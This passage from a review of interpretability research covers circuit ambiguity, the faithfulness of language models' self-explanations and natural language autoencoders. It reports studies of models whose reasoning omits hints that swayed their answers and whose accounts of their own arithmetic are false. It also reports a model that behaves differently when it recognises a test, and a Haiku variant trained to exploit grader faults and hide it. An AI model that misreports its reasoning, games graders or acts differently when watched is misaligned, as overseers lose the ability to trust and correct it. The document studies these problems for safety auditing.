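Forcing single parts to 1 resolves the ambiguity, since only {A, B} matches the full model in every column. The preference for small circuits was therefore a mistake here, because it excluded the only complete description. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers without such interventions report all the remaining explanations, in this case "either pathway suffices". In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

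### How many explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such ambiguity is by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that always gave the right answer. Each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

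They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They tested these with interchange interventions, which replace an activation with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements. Interventions therefore don't always distinguish between explanations as clearly as in the "A or B" example.

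As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. These are toy networks with very few possible inputs, so the counts can't be carried over to language models. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

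The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons (single MLP units) from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In response, Yavuz studied how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. The study used three smaller language models and questions that required two steps, such as identifying a film's hero and then that hero's enemy.

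For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This made the models prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

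Such alternatives appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test. The finding about subsets is more reliable because the search was exhaustive, but it covers only the 12 neurons selected for each question.

### Circuits that change with the analyst

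Researchers can't search every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether different analyses find the same one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran this check on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections between its parts, using sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. Mahale varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 resulting analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's criteria.

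Mahale then converted each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gave the layers mainly responsible for the behaviour and the rough size of the circuit. Two analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many parts in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) to a few parts in the late layers.

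Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the statements differed 27% of the time, versus 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but two competent auditors could still reach contradictory conclusions.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models to test whether a task's circuit stays the same from one example to the next and differs from the circuits for other tasks. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent, and a typical example shared 89% of its circuit with the circuit for the task. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's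 circuit, mainly because the circuits shared most of their MLP blocks.

Circuits of single neurons had the opposite problem. Ablating them damaged their own task far more than other tasks, but the circuit for a typical example overlapped with the task's circuit by only about 4%. These figures come from one method of finding circuits. A second method gave similar overall results but selected different parts. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the first method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56). Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features, like those in attribution graphs, do no better.

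### Whether different circuits share one mechanism

Two circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and must continue with D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of language models built for research. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections. But the connections that seemed specific to one group of words also worked for the others, and a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

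The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different parts of the network. The same procedure found circuits that differed in what they did as well as in their connections, so the tests could have detected a real difference.

Mahale argues that this reply doesn't explain the GPT-2 results. The typical pair of circuits there shared only 4% of its connections, and their behaviour agreed barely more than chance (0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed, while Mahale changed it along with the ablation and the measure of success. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten connections. Circuits that small may be fragments of a mechanism, and two fragments of the same mechanism can behave differently.

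Another response is to make circuits more stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a discovery method many times on random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that it selects almost every time. They prove that these parts stay in the circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Here p is the probability of leaving out each example, and τ is the share of runs in which a part must appear. If both are 0.9, the guarantee covers four changes. On language tasks, certified circuits needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy.

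This guarantees that the circuit is stable, but not that it is unique. In the "A or B" model, a discovery method that always breaks ties in favour of A would select {A} for every set of examples. {A} would then be certified even though it leaves out B.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without choosing an interpretation of either model's circuit. For each model, they create variants that should keep its algorithm, for example by altering parts outside its circuit. If the activations of one model's variants are as similar to the other model's activations as to their own model's, the two models probably share an algorithm, and the test's score is close to 1.

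They checked the method on transformers built to run six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm got high scores, while the average was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for a sorting model paired with a counting model. On sentences like the one about Ann and Ben, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier research. If the method is reliable, researchers could analyse a small model and apply the result to a larger one. For natural models, though, the method needs a circuit from earlier research to determine which parts can safely be altered, so any mistake in that circuit carries over to its results.

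### Complete reverse-engineering or partial understanding

Having several valid circuits is a problem mainly for researchers who want to recover the one algorithm a network really uses. Méloux and colleagues point out that others may be content with any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

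Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards the second view in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains why it stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. Its researchers were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. They had hoped to replace a model's activations with readable features, but doing so left a large error that showed no sign of going away. Networks also compensate for ablated parts, as B does for A, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Current models reason at length and use outside tools, so a circuit for a single word covers very little of what they do.

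The team now chooses a concrete task and judges its understanding by the results. In its main example, Anthropic's researchers learned something important about Claude Sonnet 4.5 without finding a circuit. They were testing the model for harmful behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. The researchers compared just two prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

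Success on a task is limited evidence of faithfulness, because subtracting a direction can have side effects. Some of the 8% could be due to these side effects rather than to the model failing to recognise the test. Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that useful results still need a comparison with a network that has learned nothing. In one experiment, simple classifiers could predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They beat chance at every layer, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of classifiers trained on randomised copies of BERT.

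Google DeepMind's team still considers complete reverse-engineering one of several reasonable bets. It wants researchers to judge that work, too, by what it achieves on practical tasks rather than by how closely its features approximate a model's activations. The analysis of modular addition partly meets this standard, because researchers could use the frequencies it recovered to tell when the circuit formed during training. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks trained on that task.

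## Language models' explanations of their own answers

A user can ask a language model to explain an answer and get a readable reply in seconds, whereas analysing a circuit takes hours of expert work even for a short prompt. But the model produces this explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may be plausible without being faithful.

### Reasoning text and explanations for the user

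Many models now write two kinds of text that look like explanations. A model writes reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, while it works on a problem, before it answers. The explanation for the user is part of the reply and is usually shorter. A language model computes each new word from the words before it, so its answer can be influenced by reasoning text but not by an explanation that comes after the answer, although that explanation may still be correct.

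The content of the two texts can differ too. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave models questions with a hint about the answer, then searched both texts for words that acknowledged the hint. Such words appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts but in none of its replies. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%. Word searches are a rough measure, because a text can mention a hint without giving it as a reason for the answer, but they can detect a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's. Evidence about the faithfulness of one text therefore doesn't apply to the other.

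### Hints that explanations leave out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues drew wide attention to unfaithful reasoning text in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls their paper the foundational demonstration for modern language models. They added cues favouring a particular answer to the models' prompts. The models' answers shifted towards that answer, but the reasoning text justified the answers on other grounds and didn't mention the cues.

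In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). They asked multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with one, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a full account of the answer should mention it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

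The rate depends heavily on the details of the test. *Lie to Me* reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, using different questions, hints and rules for what counts as an acknowledgement. Even within that study, two automatic methods of judging the models' texts gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that reasoning text that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models: when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning text left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced each of these texts with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the changed answers had depended on the reasoning text even though it omitted the hint.

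Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it would be 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user normally sees only one response. Generating more responses made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

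Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader can check the steps of an argument without knowing about the hint. But if the reader wants to know what would change the answer, an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor will mislead them, even if every sentence in it is true.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In hint experiments, researchers compare a model's text with its answers. They can also compare the text with the model's internal computation, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

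Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a case in which a language model added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the answer and the other to work out its last digit. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

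Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. The model's explanation is fluent and familiar, so a user would have no reason to doubt it. However, the graphs are incomplete, so they are stronger evidence that the two paths exist than that the model does nothing like carrying.

The same model's reasoning text was faithful when it calculated the square root of 0.64. The researchers found internal features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the result, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to intermediate steps that would lead to that result.

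### Measuring how much an explanation helps prediction

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests are losing their value because newer models increasingly ignore the hints. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead measures simulatability, in the sense of how well an observer can predict a model's answers to related questions. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
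2. The researchers pick a similar question from the same data set, usually about a person whose profile differs in one or two features. They call this the counterfactual.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the counterfactual. It predicts the first model's answer to the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

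If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.825, the gain is 0.075/0.25 = 0.30, so the explanations reduced prediction errors by 30%. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

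Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals. The pairs came from seven data sets, on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five predictor models made the predictions. The table gives the results for six of the models, in per cent:

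| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Pairs on which all five predictors were wrong despite the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

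The gain was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11% to 37%. The smallest models had the lowest gains, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain. Some errors are unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. But for Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 78%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has other causes.

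Mayne and colleagues also compared the Qwen 3 models' explanations for the user with their reasoning text. The explanations were more useful to predictors, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning texts averaged 722. One possible reason is that the instructions asked for the most important factors in the explanation but not in the reasoning.

The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations of high-confidence answers raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for explanations of the rare low-confidence answers. But high-confidence answers were correct less often than low-confidence ones (57% versus 68%). The ratings therefore gave some indication of how useful an explanation was, but not of whether the model's answer about a patient or employee was correct.

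### Explanations that mislead every predictor

For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but the count can include pairs that the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation.

The clearest example is a moral dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. The car can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside the car, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar principle and made the same two choices. Both models spared the women each time, but neither gave gender as a reason. Each model answered each version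 only once, so chance may have played a part, but the stated principle can't account for both answers.

Explanations helped least with these dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30%.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. When the profile changed to a divorced Black woman with the same job, it predicted that she earned less. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, and since both changed, it's unclear which one mattered. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did, so hidden social bias doesn't seem to be their main cause.

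### Whether models have information about themselves that others lack

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

In one pair of questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had only recently joined, while Sonnet's emphasised that her pay was low for her age and education. In the counterfactual question, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they had that model's own explanation, but were wrong when they had the other model's.

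On average, the difference was much smaller, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. The gain was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with other models', so explanations from other models provided about 90% of the benefit.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have. Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B represent. They scored each description by how well it predicted when the activation would be strong. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 on its own activations. On the same activations, Qwen3-8B scored 21.1 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8.

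Li and colleagues see this as privileged access, but much of the advantage may come from having an internal format similar to the target model's, which a related model can also have. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 49.3. Llama-3.1-70B needed an extra layer to convert the activations into its own format, and it scored only 12.6 until the researchers trained this layer in advance.

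In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same data about how edits to a prompt changed the behaviour of one of them. That model predicted the effects of new edits on itself no better than the other model did, so they found no privileged access. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, no better than they predicted other models'.

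These findings are compatible if a model's advantage is mostly information about its general tendencies. An outside model's explanations would lack some of that information, as in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. But an outside model could learn it from examples, as in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, and the advantage would disappear.

### Whether good predictions mean a true account

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour and still be false about the process, as the sum 36 + 59 shows. Anyone who believes that the model carries the 1 will correctly predict that it answers 85 to 27 + 58. The simulatability test wouldn't expose the error, because a predictor that can add would be right without the explanation, so the explanation wouldn't improve its accuracy.

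An explanation can also predict behaviour because the same training shaped both. Suppose a model has learned to associate being new to a job with leaving it. When it predicts whether an employee will leave, its answer will often depend on how long they have worked there, and its explanation will often mention this, even if the explanation doesn't draw on the computation behind that answer. The reader still learns something true about the model's general tendencies, which a merely plausible explanation wouldn't offer. But in a particular case, such as the dilemma with the swapped genders, something else may decide the answer.

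Some of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. When a model's answer to the counterfactual was the same as before, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. A text that gives several good reasons for the original answer might reduce these errors even if those weren't the model's actual reasons, which would help explain why other models' explanations worked almost as well.

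The gain also depends on which model makes the predictions. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with Qwen3-32B as the predictor, a normalized gain of 34%, and from 79.4% to 84.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, a normalized gain of 23%. A gain of 30% therefore reflects both the explanation and the predictors used, and stronger predictors might benefit less.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models used to predict another model's answers may rely mainly on their own ability to do the task. They tested these predictors on text classifiers, with examples chosen so that the classifier was wrong half the time. A predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5, but on several data sets predictors scored above 0.7 with only the task description and the class names. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors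 without any information about the classifier, probably because the same texts confuse both. Explanations then improved the predictions only slightly.

One remedy is to replace the class names with neutral labels such as "Class 1", so that the predictor has to use the explanation. But Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation could then get the best score just by revealing which label meant "surgeon". Mayne and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because it subtracts predictors' accuracy without explanations. A low gain is still ambiguous, since the explanation may be uninformative or the predictor may have failed to use it.

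The positive results are reasonable evidence that models' explanations often mention facts that matter to their answers, but much weaker evidence about how the models used those facts.

### From short profiles to real conversations

The main experiment made prediction easier by using short questions with two possible answers and counterfactuals that changed little. The gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of changed features from one to five. On written questions about social stereotypes, the gain was only 9.4% for that model and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by Hong and Roth, also found that explanations help, but again in a single domain.

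The possible causes of an answer are far more varied in real use. Karvonen and colleagues ran models on real user prompts, looked for surprising behaviour, and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with the function call randomNum(10, 2), which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", which suggests 10 is an upper limit. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 responses.

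A faithful explanation would have to identify the parameter names as the cause from among everything in a 50-line program, whereas a patient profile lists only about a dozen features. A long task also involves many decisions, which may depend on earlier ones, so an explanation of a few sentences will leave most of them out. Mayne and colleagues describe extending their measure from classification to free text as an open problem. Their results therefore give no reason to assume that a model's account of an hour of programming is equally reliable.

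### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training rewards good answers and convincing explanations but rarely checks the explanations against the answers. Several newer methods add this check. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes the most direct one, rewarding a model for mentioning the factors that changed its decision and leaving out those that didn't.

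Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning text that lets a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. When a question contains a planted cue, the text should report that the cue changed the answer only if it did. The model may still rely on the cue as long as the text reflects this. Training improved detection of the cue's influence by 35 points on a 100-point scale, but for more general changes to the question, it improved prediction by only 2 points. The benefit also did not extend to cues against an answer rather than for it. Good results on tests with planted cues can therefore greatly overstate how faithful a model's reasoning text is in general.

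In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train models to describe their own policies accurately. In their example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's stated rule was not to respond to requests that involve discrimination, but the model complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Their method generates a rule and a response separately, scores whether the two agree, and uses the score to adjust either one. Adjusting the rules raised another model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Adjusting the responses reduced the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%.

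Adjusting a model's behaviour to match an explanation makes the explanation true by changing the model, which heat maps and surrogates cannot do. But the score measures whether the model's responses agree with the rule, so a model can score highly even if it refuses requests through a process the rule doesn't mention.

Pres and colleagues also tested a case where they could check the answers exactly. They trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, and then asked it to state the probabilities. At first it could imitate many coins whose probabilities it could not state correctly. After consistency training, the R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for coins not used in that training.

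Karvonen and colleagues compared training models to predict their own behaviour with training them to explain it. Models that learned to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour also improved on new types of prompt, and came close to the accuracy of a much stronger outside model. The open-ended explanations that models learned to write helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' specific, confident statements about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

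## Translating a language model's internal activations into text

Because a language model's explanations of its own answers can be unfaithful, researchers also try to translate its activations directly. But nobody knows the correct meaning of an activation, so there are no labels to train a translator on. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders work without labels by turning an activation into a description and then rebuilding the activation from it. The description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

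### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list that it has learned. Each direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation. For an activation h, an encoder calculates an amount fᵢ for each direction dᵢ. No amount is negative and most are zero. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its amount and adds up the results to get the copy ĥ. A common version of the training objective minimises

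‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that neither term requires the directions to be readable. A person or another model names each direction afterwards by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. The name may fit those texts but describe something only correlated with what the direction represents.

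The second term makes the autoencoder lose information. Suppose λ is 0.5 and an activation consists of 3 units of one direction and 0.2 units of another, at right angles to the first. The total is lowest when the autoencoder uses 2.75 units of the first and none of the second, so the weaker part disappears and the stronger part comes out too small. The error that remains when autoencoders reconstruct the activations of real language models was one reason Google DeepMind was disappointed with reverse-engineering.

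Training the autoencoder again may not produce the same features. If the list has room for one more direction, the autoencoder might split a "dog" direction into large and small dogs, or a "cat" direction into long-haired and short-haired cats. If both splits reduce the total equally, the random starting weights determine which one it learns. As with circuits, several explanations can fit equally well.

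### From an activation to English and back

Researchers at Anthropic replaced the list of directions with ordinary English in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two modified copies of the language model they want to explain:

- The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation. At one position, the prompt contains the activation itself instead of a word. The verbalizer replies with a few short passages of text.
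- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the verbalizer's text, and a final learned step turns its last activation into an estimate of the original.

The activations come from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the researchers scale each one to length 1. If z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the activation rebuilt from it, training minimises the average squared error

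L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Training has two stages, because a plain copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it. In the first, supervised stage, the researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would have to take into account to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's answers from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the answers. After this stage, the FVE was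 about 0.3 to 0.4.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. In the version for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. If the squared errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first description more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same pairs of descriptions and activations. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

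The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The supervised stage, together with a penalty for moving too far from the writing style learned in that stage, keeps the text in English.

### Changing a rhyme by editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the text describes something that affects the model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break between the two already mentioned a rabbit several times.

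The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout this text. The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them, Δ, to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.

α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the new rhyme appeared about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, so the text doesn't capture everything the model needs to plan a rhyme. Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the intervention may also have just made that word more likely.

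A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but a system instruction implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and applying the difference in the same way made odd answers much more common, although the edit contained no numbers. This is better evidence that the text captured something that affected the model's choice. However, the model's behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup on the public version of the model.

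They also checked whether the verbalizer was passing information to the reconstructor in a private code. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". In four open models, 80% to 87% of the NLA texts for the resulting activations named the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none named the subtracted word. The text therefore follows the content of the activation closely, at least for single words.

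### How often the text is false

NLA texts also contain many confabulations, which are fluent, specific but false statements. Confabulations about the input are easy to check. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but also mentioned a particular chronicle that the passage didn't. Such errors were about equally common throughout training.

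Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true statements in NLA texts from false ones. Statements about general themes were true more often than those about names or quotations. True statements were also more likely to recur in the texts for neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deletion is a poor test of any single statement. The researchers therefore read NLA texts for recurring themes and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

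The problem may be worse in open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three of them and found that unsupported statements became more common as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of statements either contradicted the input or had no support in it. These percentages aren't exact rates of falsehood, because a statement the input doesn't support can still be true. In one example, the input gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The text from one of the researchers' own NLAs correctly mentioned a real name, but suggested "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

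The text also includes statements about what the model is planning or why, which nobody can check against the input. Errors in the checkable statements are a reason to distrust these too, but the two kinds may have different error rates.

### What auditors gained

NLAs are mainly meant for auditing models for hidden problems. In one test, researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed faults in the program that grades answers during training, and to conceal this. The model had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an auditing agent had to find the single motive behind them.

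Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that auditors without access to the model's training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time when they had an NLA. Without one, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders tended to reveal individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but not the motive.

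Most audits still failed. The setup was favourable because the researchers built the NLA from a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the planted knowledge, although its training texts did not. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs for a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not the grading program.

NLAs have also helped researchers diagnose a problem that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian long before the answer began, so researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

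An auditor may not need an NLA to think of such a cause, though. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour in this and three other published cases to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, a model's first three guesses included the cause the NLA had suggested in at least 60% of attempts. The NLA could still help an auditor choose between the guesses, but only if its text is reliable enough.

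Anthropic also uses NLAs to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The NLA's text indicated this for 26% of problems in a popular programming test and for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. No one can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect whether it does. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, and adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised it.

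### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these results don't establish that the NLA is right to describe the model's internal state as a suspicion of being tested. Some internal state does differ between tests and ordinary use, but the results would be the same if that state represented the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark.

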